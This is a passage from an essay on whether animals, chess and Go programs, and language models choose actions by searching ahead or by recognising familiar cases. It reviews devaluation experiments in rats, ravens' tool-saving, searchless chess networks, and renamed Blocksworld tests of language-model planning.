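None of these theorems shows that an agent uses its model to choose. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it. Similarly, a surveyor could draw a rough map of a region from a list of driving times between every pair of its towns, but a driver who looks up one of those times does not consult a map.

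Suppose someone built a table with the best action for every Blocksworld goal, including bets about what each move will do. In Blocksworld, a given move from a given state always has the same result, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, and the error bound is zero. An experimenter could recover all the rules of the puzzle from the table's answers, and would arrive at the same model from a planner that gave the same answers. But the table would produce each answer by looking up one entry, without predicting or comparing anything.

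So a collection of responses that serves enough different goals must contain as much information about the world as a model does, even if the agent acquired those responses one at a time and chooses among them by recognition. People who think recognition is enough can accept this, because their view allows a recogniser to know something about how the world works. To find out whether an agent also searches, an experimenter needs evidence besides its answers to these bets, such as what happens inside it while it chooses.

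## How animals and people respond when the goal or the route changes

Experimenters cannot list everything an animal has stored, but they can test how it chooses actions by controlling what it has practised. The animal first learns that an action brings some outcome, such as food. The experimenter then changes how much the animal wants the outcome, or changes the route to it, while keeping the animal away from the action. The animal's first choice when it can act again matters most, because nothing has happened yet to weaken a stored response. An animal repeating a stored response should act as before, while one acting for the outcome it expects can change immediately.

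The idea that animals only store responses goes back to Edward Thorndike. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes how Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pressed a lever or pulled a string. A cat clawed and bit at everything until it happened to do the right thing, and over many trials it escaped sooner. Thorndike concluded that the cats never understood that the act opened the door. According to his Law of Effect, a good outcome strengthens the link between a situation and a response, but the animal stores nothing about the outcome, so it relies only on recognition in the narrow sense.

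Some animals repeat learned movements even when the route changes. In 1908, Carr and Watson shortened an alley in a maze that their rats knew well, and the rats ran into the end wall.

### Latent learning

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested three groups of rats in a maze made of T-shaped junctions, with one path to the goal box and many dead ends. They counted how many dead ends each rat entered on its daily run. One group always found food in the goal box, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found any. The third found none for ten days, then found food on day 11.

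On day 12, the third group's errors dropped sharply. Blaisdell reports that these rats did at least as well as those that had found food from the start. They had apparently learned the layout before there was any food to find, and used that knowledge once food was available. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The food on day 11 was itself a reward, so it could have strengthened the turns the rats had just made, which would fit the view that rats only store responses. But those turns included the day's mistakes, and it is unclear how one meal would strengthen the right turns at every junction and not the wrong ones. A more serious limitation is that the rats did not need a full map, because the change was a new reward on a familiar path, which the successor representation also handles.

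Tolman and Gleitman avoided the objection in 1949 by making the change outside the maze. Their rats found equal food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, one end dark and the other lit. The experimenters then shocked them in a dark room elsewhere. Back in the maze, the rats preferred the lit end, although nothing bad had happened to them at the dark one. But if the rats could see from the junction which end was dark, a new fear of darkness would explain their choice, even if they had no expectation about where each arm led.

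### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, designed a stricter test. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind for free. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), they did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, after the rats had eaten the relevant food.

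When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered anything. Psychologists call this a test in extinction, and it keeps the rats from learning during the test that pressing now brings a food they dislike. Rats with an aversion to the food that the lever had delivered pressed less than rats with an aversion to a different food. Both groups had been ill, and later tests showed that their aversions were about equally strong, so neither illness alone nor a stronger aversion in one group can explain the difference.

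In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained each rat to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, using sugar solution and food pellets. After the experimenters made one reward unpleasant, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it but not on the other. Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result in 1998 by letting rats eat their fill of one reward for an hour just before the test. A general loss of appetite or energy would not explain these results, because it would have affected both actions.

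These results are hard to explain if the rat has stored only a response, or a single number for how well pressing has been rewarded. It must have stored something about which food each action brings. This is a very simple case of means selection, because the rat only has to recall one outcome per action. Papineau's two linked dispositions could produce the same behavior.

Planning further ahead seems to be harder for rats. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after drinking the solution. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the solution. The next day, when the actions no longer produced sugar solution, the rats that had received lithium chloride immediately performed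 the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats performed the first action less often only if they had tasted the sugar solution again after the illness.

These rats seem to have needed to experience how bad the sugar now tasted before the change affected the earlier step. A rat that worked backwards from the spoiled reward should lose interest in the whole sequence. Balleine and colleagues suggest that different processes control the two actions, and that the last action responds more directly to the changed food.

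### What practice does

With enough training, rats can become insensitive to a change in the goal. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that moderately trained rats press a lever less for a food they no longer want, while heavily trained rats may keep pressing. Before the food changes, both groups look the same, because both press for food they like. The test shows that only the moderately trained rats were pressing because of the food, which is good evidence that the same behaviour can begin as means selection and end as habit.

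This has been difficult to reproduce in people. De Wit and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to such a change, and all five of their own attempts to show the effect failed, including two that repeated that experiment. In one of the five, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. One group had two training trials with each warning signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. If the extra practice had created a habit, the students with more training should have kept pressing the pedal for the safe wrist more often than the others, but they did not.

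Even in rats, practice does not always produce habits. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats after a number of presses that was fixed for some rats and varied for others. The rats' sensitivity to the outcome seemed to grow with training. So practice can turn a choice of means into a habit, but we can't tell whether it has from the amount of practice alone.

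### The two-step task

Spoiling a food gives the experimenter one informative observation per animal. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduces a game that gives one after almost every round. Seventeen people played 201 rounds. In each round, the player chose one of two symbols, which led to one of two further pairs of options. Each symbol led to its usual pair 70 percent of the time and to the other pair 30 percent. The player then chose from that pair and either won money or did not. The chances of winning changed slowly, so players always had something to learn.

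Suppose the left symbol leads to a red pair 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and the right symbol has the reverse odds. A player chooses left, lands on blue, and wins. If she repeats a rewarded choice, she will choose left again. If she uses the odds, she will choose right, because blue now looks better and right is more likely to lead to it. If she had rated both pairs at 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.6, left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

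A purely model-free player is therefore more likely to repeat a first choice after any win. A purely model-based player is less likely to repeat it if the win came by an unusual route. The players showed both patterns, tending to repeat choices that had led to a win, but less so when the route had been unusual. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 percent model-free and 39 percent model-based. People differed a good deal, with 14 of the 17 showing the sign of model-free choice and 10 showing the sign of model-based choice.

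The researchers also scanned the players' brains and examined the ventral striatum, a region whose activity tracks the difference between expected and actual reward. Many researchers had linked this region to model-free learning alone. Its activity reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and it reflected the model-based ones more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. This makes it less likely that the brain contains an isolated model-free learner. It does not show that a single process makes both kinds of prediction, because the region could be combining the results of two.

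The 39 percent does not measure how well people can plan, because even players who could plan had little reason to do so. Computer simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning in this game earns no more than repeating choices that were rewarded.

A player could also produce the model-based pattern without planning. Over many rounds, they might learn the rule "after a win on blue, choose right" and then follow it like any other habit, with the previous round as part of the situation that triggers it. But if the rule hardly increases winnings, learning it from winnings alone would be slow, and 201 rounds may be too few.

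### Ravens that save a tool

In the experiments described so far, the subjects chose among actions they had already performed in the same setting. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens would prepare for a future event by taking an object they had no immediate use for. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so success at these tasks would be harder to attribute to a specialised instinct than skill at storing food, which might be one because wild ravens hide food.

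Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each version of the task. In one version, a raven learned in a few trials that a particular stone would release food from an apparatus, and had a chance to learn that certain other objects would not. The next day, it saw the apparatus with food inside but had no stone. The experimenters took the apparatus away, and an hour later, in a different place, they offered the raven a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the apparatus back fifteen minutes after the raven chose. In the other version, the raven had 35 training trials in which it gave a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. The person later returned to trade.

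The table lists the choices in the order the researchers ran the tests. In two tests, the tray also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat immediately, although it could get better food with the stone or cap.

| Wait before the object was useful | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
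| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

A raven choosing at random would have picked the useful object a quarter of the time, or a fifth when there was food on the tray. Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize each bird's first trial in each version of the task, because the bird had not yet experienced the delay or been rewarded for choosing from the tray. All eight first choices were correct, and the birds then used the object in six cases. The researchers also argue that the ravens did not just like the stone and the cap for their own sake, because ravens that did would have chosen these objects over the food equally often whether or not they had to wait.

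But the ravens had already earned food with both objects. *Great apes can defer exchange*, an earlier study in which chimpanzees and orangutans saved objects to trade later, raised this same problem. After so much training, the apes might have picked the object because it had often brought rewards, and separately remembered how to trade it when the chance came.

### Lind's simulation

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this kind of explanation by simulating the ravens. The simulated bird has two kinds of memory. One holds v, the strength of its tendency to respond to a thing in a certain way, such as picking up the stone. The other holds w, the learned value of the thing itself. After each step, both move towards the value of whatever came next:

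Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of what came next, high for food and zero for an apparatus, and w′ is its learned value. The learning rate α is 0.2, so each step closes a fifth of the gap. The bird usually picks the response with the highest v, but sometimes tries another.

When using the stone on the apparatus brings food, the apparatus itself gains value for the animal. This value matters because it strengthens the animal's tendency to pick up the stone, which leads to the apparatus. Animal trainers use the same effect when they click before giving food, until the animal will work for the click alone.

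Suppose a simulated bird makes no mistakes in training, its actions carry no penalty, the better food is worth 6, and every tendency starts at 1. After eight training trials, its tendency to pick up the stone has risen to about 3.1. After 35 trials, as many as the real ravens had with the cap, it would be almost 6. After five attempts with a useless object, the tendency to pick up that object falls to about 0.3. The small food is worth 2, so the bird will usually leave it and take the stone. It doesn't represent the apparatus, the delay or the later meal when it chooses.

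The simulation therefore depends on prior training in which the bird uses the right object and receives food. Training with the useless objects helps too, but Kabadayi and Osvath did not report how much their ravens had, so Lind assumed five attempts. He also assumed that the birds already had everyday skills such as holding objects. When he removed w and left only responses strengthened by immediate reward, the simulated birds never learned to prefer the stone or the cap and increasingly chose the small food.

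With w included, the simulation reproduces the main pattern in the table. The simulated birds choose the right object from the start and usually pass up the small food. The long wait makes little difference, because learned values last. The simulated birds also do best when they can use the object immediately. Lind's explanation is that every correct choice in that test soon brought food, whereas in the tests with a delay the birds got food only every other time they chose the object.

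The simulation did not match the real ravens exactly. The simulated birds did worse with the stone, perhaps because the real ravens had a lifetime of experience with people and objects. When the small food first appeared, the real ravens' choice of the cap dropped more than the simulation predicted.

The absence of wrong choices in the final test is also only weak evidence against Lind. The birds' first choices were right before that test could teach them anything, but there were only seven such choices. If each bird had kept to its success rate from the earlier test with food on the tray, there would still have been about a one in ten chance of all seven being correct. The birds also walked past the apparatus or the trader just before choosing, which could have prompted the right choice.

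Lind's simulation does not explain everything the ravens did. Several of them hid the object during the wait, for the first time in their training, but a simulated bird can only take an object, use it or do nothing. It also could not have found a way to open the apparatus without the stone, as one female did on her ninth trial with it. Her method is the clearest example of a new means in the experiment, but she may have found it by trial and error. On balance, the simulation accounts for the choices from the tray well enough that they are not good evidence of planning.

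### Whether association is enough

Some philosophers argue that a few animals reason about means, and that purely associative accounts cannot explain this reasoning. On their definition, an animal reasons instrumentally if it brings about a state it does not value for its own sake, because it understands that this state will help it reach a goal. The animal doesn't need language for this, since it could use something like a causal diagram or imagine how events would unfold.

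They contrast this with chaining, in which each step of a sequence has become rewarding because it leads to the next. Chaining links situations to responses but not responses to their outcomes, so an animal that only chains will carry on whether or not it currently wants the outcome. Rats do not behave this way when they press a lever less for a food they have eaten their fill of. These philosophers also cite animals that seem to learn what an action does by watching, without having performed it. They consider the evidence for instrumental reasoning in rodents, primates, and crows and their relatives substantial but not conclusive.

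Lind's simulated raven only chains. It takes the stone because the stone itself has become valuable, so it does not meet the definition. If an experimenter spoiled the food reward away from the apparatus, the simulated raven would still choose the stone at its next opportunity. As it stands, Lind's model therefore cannot explain the rats' behaviour. He acknowledges that it has no motivational states such as hunger, and says that these could be added as internal stimuli. But the bird would still have to learn which objects are worth taking in each state, whereas the rats adjusted without any practice at the lever after the food changed.

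The evidence from rats makes the philosophers' argument work against chaining, but the argument does not rule out every associative explanation. Blaisdell explains the same results by an association between the response and its outcome, so that thinking of the lever brings the pellet to mind. Whether this counts as reasoning is partly a question of terminology. Either way, the rat's choice depends on what it expects to get, so it involves more than recognition in the narrow sense.

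Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, recommends that when animals seem to solve a problem suddenly, like the chimpanzees that stacked boxes to reach bananas, researchers study this as means-end reasoning rather than insight. Psychologists often identify insight in people by the "aha" feeling they report, and animals can't report one. In one of Shupe's cases, a 1929 experiment, Norman Maier reported that rats took a new shortcut through a maze, which he attributed to their combining two experiences they had never had together. A shortcut is a change of route, so it is closer to what the ravens would have to show.

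### An experiment that would separate the views

Lind recommends testing in extinction, as researchers do with spoiled foods. This doesn't require a new kind of task. Experimenters could teach ravens to use a stone in an apparatus to get meat, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for cheese. They would then let each bird eat meat until it wanted no more, and offer it a tray holding both objects, with the apparatus and the person out of sight. Because picking up an object is the first action in a sequence, Balleine and colleagues' results suggest that the birds should have a chance to taste meat while full of it before the test.

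A bird that passes the test might only have learned which food each object leads to. To check this, the experimenters could put cheese in the apparatus and give the meat to the trader while another group of birds watches without taking part. These birds would then eat their fill of meat before choosing from the tray.

| What guides the raven's choice | Full of meat | Full of meat, after watching the foods change places |
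|---|---|---|
| The stored value of each object, as in Lind's simulation | Same as before | Same as before |
| A stored link from each object to a food | Cap | Cap |
| Working through the steps from object to apparatus or trader to food | Cap | Stone |

The experimenters should count only each bird's first choice and pair the objects with different foods for different birds. If ravens picked between the stone and the cap at random, five birds would all choose correctly about 3 percent of the time, so even a small group could give a useful result. Someone who thinks recognition is enough could still suggest that the ravens had met such swaps before and learned how to respond, so the experimenters would need birds whose history they knew.

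## How much of strong chess and Go play is search

Board games are a good place to measure how much pattern recognition can achieve without search. Chess players make thousands of choices, whereas animal experiments yield a few informative ones per subject. Players' Elo ratings, calculated from results against other rated players, measure how well those choices turn out. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91 percent. Researchers can also switch off a program's search and let the trained network choose moves on its own.

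### What chess masters remember

Dreyfus and Simon both thought that masters find promising moves by recognition. The best-known evidence is a memory experiment in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), in which a master, a strong amateur and a beginner looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

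Chase and Simon think the master did better because he saw the board in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that he could store as single items, and not simply because he had a better memory. They treated a pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the start of a new chunk. The first chunk the master recalled averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three common types: pawn chains, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

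Three players is a small sample, and later experiments found that strong players do have some advantage on random positions. But their large advantage on real positions still needs explaining, and an earlier finding by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot suggests that whatever explains it also matters for playing skill. De Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but were much better at thinking of the right moves. If masters search no more than others but recognise far more, recognition is the obvious source of their strength.

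The experiment does not show this directly, because nobody in it had to choose a move. Players might also remember real positions well because they have spent years searching through similar ones. On Chase and Simon's account, perception supplies good moves "for subsequent processing", so the master still has to check where they lead.

### Chess at speed

Another way to separate recognition from search is to leave players little time to search. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) used tournament records of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. That is less than 5 percent of the normal time, or about seven seconds a move in a 40-move game. In three samples of tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). If blitz mostly tests fast processes such as recognition,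 then differences in those processes seem to explain most of the differences in skill.

The 81 percent figure measures how well blitz results predict normal ratings, not how much of a player's strength comes from recognition. If extra time for search made every player exactly 300 points stronger, blitz results would predict normal ratings perfectly despite search's contribution. Burns himself writes that search is undoubtedly important.

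The inference also assumes that blitz players hardly search. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes this and argues that stronger players calculate more accurately. Seven seconds is long enough to follow a short line of moves, and players who calculate well with two hours on the clock probably also calculate well with five minutes. If so, the correlation could reflect skill at search as much as skill at recognition.

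Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, measured how much strength Garry Kasparov lost when he played about half a dozen grandmasters at once, which left him little time to look ahead. They found that he was only slightly weaker, by about 100 rating points. Critics replied that losing 100 points would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. Still, a player who is tenth in the world with much less time to search must be relying heavily on recognition or searching very fast.

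Extra time should help only where search can change the choice of move. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek et al., 2025) tested this with two positions that each occurred thousands of times in online games. In one, the move that looks best one step ahead is also the best after a deep search. In the other, a deep search finds a different move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time made better moves only in the second position. The weakest players improved the most there, while the strongest already chose good moves in the fastest games.

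We can't determine from these data whether strong players recognise the better move or work it out faster. The players also chose how fast to play, so those in slow games may have differed from those in fast ones. But the comparison does show a benefit from thinking time in a position where the first attractive move is wrong, as it is in the three-block problem.

### Practice and planning depth

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated how far ahead people look by analysing their moves, which memory tests and blitz results do not measure. In the game they used, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is easy to learn but has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions, too many to memorise.

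The researchers built a computer model of a player. It estimates the value of a position by counting patterns of pieces on the board, then explores a tree of possible continuations and drops the branches that look bad. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as a distracted person might. They fitted the model to each person's moves and measured that person's planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the model's tree. The fitted model also predicted moderately well how long people took to move and which squares they looked at.

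Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, although they played faster in later sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 points overall, of which Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players did not get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. In a sample of 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, depth also increased with experience, and these judgements improved too.

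This is stronger evidence for search than the chess studies are for recognition, because the researchers tested a model of how players choose moves. However, the largest part of the gain came from noticing what was on the board, a form of recognition. Better players were also better at reconstructing the patterns the model relies on. The researchers suggest that sharper recognition lets a player evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. If so, practice improves search partly by improving recognition.

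Looking further ahead did not always help, either. When the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, those with more time planned more deeply but played no better. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit.

The increase in depth is more certain than the absolute depths. The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that people plan the later moves only loosely, and that the estimate falls if the model can stop searching once its decision is unlikely to change.

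De Groot's finding that masters search no deeper than weaker players may be compatible with this study, because his weaker players were already experts, while the people in the four-in-a-row experiment were learning a new game. Search depth could grow quickly at first and then level off, so that masters differ from good amateurs in recognition rather than depth. Chess also has many patterns that take years to learn, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of such patterns to matter more in chess than in four-in-a-row.

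### Networks with the search switched off

Researchers can test how much search contributes to a program's play by removing it, whereas with people they have to infer it. In 2017 DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from its own searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network simply played the move to which it gave the highest probability. An earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the professional Fan Hui by five games to none was rated 3,144 on the same scale, so the network alone was close to professional strength. But taken literally, the Elo formula implies that with a 2,130-point deficit, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

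*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, each playing in three ways.

| How the program chose its move | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Took the move its network rated most probable | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Had its network evaluate the position after each legal move | 1,992 | 2,418 |
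| Searched with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 2,858 |

A program that evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best searches one step deep, because it compares where its moves lead, though Ruoss and colleagues count the first two ways as playing without search. Searching one step deep added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela Chess Zero. The 400 simulations added another 478 and 440.

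The search relies on the network throughout and would play badly with a bad one, so these gaps do not separate the strength due to recognition from the strength due to search. Leela Chess Zero with one step of look-ahead came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so better recognition can make up for much less search.

The gap also depends on how much the program searches. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to copy the larger one, reached 2,873 with the same amount of search, so search did not make up for its weaker judgement.

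### A searchless player taught by a search engine

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own chess player, a transformer with 270 million parameters. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, it rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one.

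The network earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Stockfish was rated 2,713 against programs when it chose moves using the same 50-millisecond evaluations that the network was trained on. The network should therefore score less than 10 percent against this version of Stockfish.

The results show how well a network can learn to approximate the results of a search, but every evaluation it trained on came from an engine that had looked ahead, so they do not show that it could have been trained without search. Better evaluations might not have helped much, however. When the researchers trained a smaller network on evaluations for which Stockfish had ten times as long, it solved about as many chess puzzles as before. At least for that network, the limit seems to have been its ability to learn from the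 results of search rather than the quality of those results.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that the network cannot be relying on memory, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in its training data. Fewer than 2 percent of their puzzle positions were in the training set, yet the network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles. They conclude that large transformers can approximate algorithms and are not "mere" pattern recognisers. The network cannot just be looking up remembered positions, but it could still be using recognition in the narrow sense. That requires only a likeness to earlier cases, just as Klein's fire officers did not need to have seen the same fire before.

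### Where the searchless player fails

Some of the network's failures have little to do with search. It receives the current position without the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would let either player claim a draw. A player with perfect judgement would have the same problem without knowing the earlier moves.

The network fails in a more revealing way when it is winning easily. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves, but it chose a move that led to mate in five. Both moves fell into the top category of its estimates, so the estimates didn't favor the faster one. On the next turn it might switch to another winning plan, and then to another, without ever finishing the game. It sometimes drew or even lost from such positions. This is partly because the researchers labeled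 every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning, however long it took. But a program that searched could find a mate in three and play it out, regardless of its estimates.

To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the network's five best moves when the network gave each a more than 99 percent chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. So the player rated 2,895 did use search, but only to finish games it had almost won.

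The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, according to a chess master who looked at its games. This is one possible reason for its lower rating against programs, which are more likely than people to exploit such mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues mention two others: people often resign lost games while programs play on, and ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable. The gap of almost 600 points therefore does not measure how much the network loses by not searching.

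In some positions, such as fortresses, recognition may work better than a short search. A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break through. A program that looks ten moves ahead may evaluate the position as winning for the stronger side because that side still has more pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network from the Leela project finds the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluates the position as a draw.

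### Searchless play since 2024

Newer networks play well without search, but programs still gain from adding it. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that even looking one step ahead with a value network beat using networks that name a move directly. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a Leela network without search won all five games against a person rated over 2,100, a small test against an opponent well below grandmaster level. *Chessformer* (2026) trains a 191-million-parameter network to play without search, then puts it into the full Leela program. With search, programs using such networks finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments, where better pattern recognition helped by improving the search.

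Part of the remaining gap may come from how researchers train these networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a network that imitates a search learns moves that suit a player who searches. A sacrifice that is excellent for a program that can calculate the follow-up may be disastrous for one that cannot. The searchless player's mistakes also lead to positions that rarely occur in the games it learned from. The paper proposes training the network by self-play without search, so that it learns from its own results. If this works well, the strength of a program such as AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off underestimates what recognition alone could achieve.

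Like the copy of AlphaZero's network, a "searchless" player may still search within its layers. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* trains a network to look ahead internally, and other networks might learn to do this without being explicitly trained to.

### Positions that defeat familiar patterns

A better test would use positions in which the familiar move is wrong. Many attacks on a castled king begin with a bishop sacrifice that usually leads to mate but fails if one defending piece can reach a key square. An experimenter could build pairs of positions that differ only in where that piece stands, and use a deep search to confirm that the sacrifice wins in one and loses in the other. The same network would then play both positions, first without search and then with increasing amounts of it.

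A network that matches positions by overall likeness should sacrifice the bishop in both positions. If search corrects the mistake, the experimenter can measure how much search it takes. The test would also need equally unusual positions where the familiar move still works, to show whether the network fails just because the board looks strange. Ruoss and colleagues have published their training data, so experimenters could check whether it contains similar traps.

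The closest work is *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which tests a searchless network on positions unlike those in its training. As the title indicates, it attributes compositionality to the network, meaning the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. This ability goes beyond remembering whole positions, but it differs from noticing that a familiar attack fails in a particular case. Sorting puzzles by the number of moves to mate, as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* does, would not show whether a network can notice this either, since a five-move mate may follow a well-known pattern.

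If a network without search handled the paired positions as well as one with search, defenders of recognition would have a much stronger case. Opponents could still argue that the network had worked out the defender's reply internally, and only examining the network could answer that objection. Experimenters could also change the goal, for example by asking for the quickest checkmate delivered by a pawn. If someone changed a search program's test for success to match, it could find a short one from the rules alone. Ruoss and colleagues' network has no way to take the new goal into account, regardless of its rating, because it estimates only the chance of winning.

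## Whether language models work out plans or recall them

Unlike the searchless chess network, a language model can take on a new goal when someone describes the goal and the available actions in words. It can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. But its training text includes a vast number of problems with their solutions, so when it gives a correct plan, it may have worked the plan out or pieced it together from plans in that text.

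### Approximate retrieval

The best-known argument that language models recall plans predates reasoning models. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what it stores, a language model reconstructs a continuation of the prompt word by word, using probabilities learned in training. It can therefore combine parts of many texts into a new one, but it may also fail to reproduce any single text correctly. Approximate retrieval is close to recognition in the narrow sense, except that the response may combine many earlier cases.

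According to Kambhampati, a planner must know which actions are available and what they do, and must assemble them into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. He thinks language models are good at supplying the knowledge but bad at assembling the sequence. A model's plan for a wedding can look fine because nobody checks whether each step is possible at that point in the plan. He suspects that many reported successes come from tasks whose steps hardly interact, or from people who keep prompting until the plan works. Those people are then doing the planning themselves, like the questioners who unknowingly gave the horse Clever Hans his answers.

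A correct answer does not show on its own whether a language model worked it out or recalled it. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?". The first candidates to hear it had to work out an answer. Today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has been trained on far more of these lists than any candidate has read.

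He still thinks language models can help with planning. He recommends letting a model propose plans while a separate program checks them and reports any errors, so that the model can try again. The combined system selects plans by their consequences, even if the model only recalls them.

### The same puzzle under other names

Kambhampati's group tried to separate recall from planning by changing the words of a puzzle while keeping its structure. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave several models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Each prompt described the four actions (picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it), the starting arrangement and the goal, and some prompts also included a solved example. A program checked whether every action in the model's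 plan was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

In the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, the actions have names such as "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". Another version uses random strings instead. The rules for when each action is possible and what it changes stay the same, so swapping the words turns a solution to an ordinary problem into a solution to its renamed counterpart.

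An agent that works out where actions lead needs only the rules for what each action does. Classical planners, programs that search for a plan using a formal description of the actions, solve renamed problems exactly as they solve ordinary ones. But renaming removes most of a problem's resemblance to earlier texts about stacking blocks. If a model's score falls on renamed problems, the model must have been relying on something besides the problem's structure, and remembered text is the obvious candidate.

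GPT-4, given one solved example, solved 34.3 percent of the ordinary problems and 4.3 percent of the renamed ones. It solved only 2 percent when the new names were random strings, which don't have the misleading associations of words like "attack". Such words might confuse even a reader who can plan, because they suggest effects that the rules don't give them. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's published set of planning tests, also treats such a fall as a sign of pattern matching.

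The group later told GPT-4 which ordinary word each strange word stood for. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that the model's score on the renamed problems rose only to 10 percent. Language models translate well, so a model that could translate a problem and then apply its ordinary Blocksworld skill should have scored much closer to its result on the ordinary problems.

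GPT-4's faulty plans still helped a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid plan. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it these plans as starting points in 2023, it needed fewer search steps than when it started from an empty or random plan. Recall can therefore narrow a search, much as AlphaZero's network does, even though it cannot replace the search.

### What changed with o1

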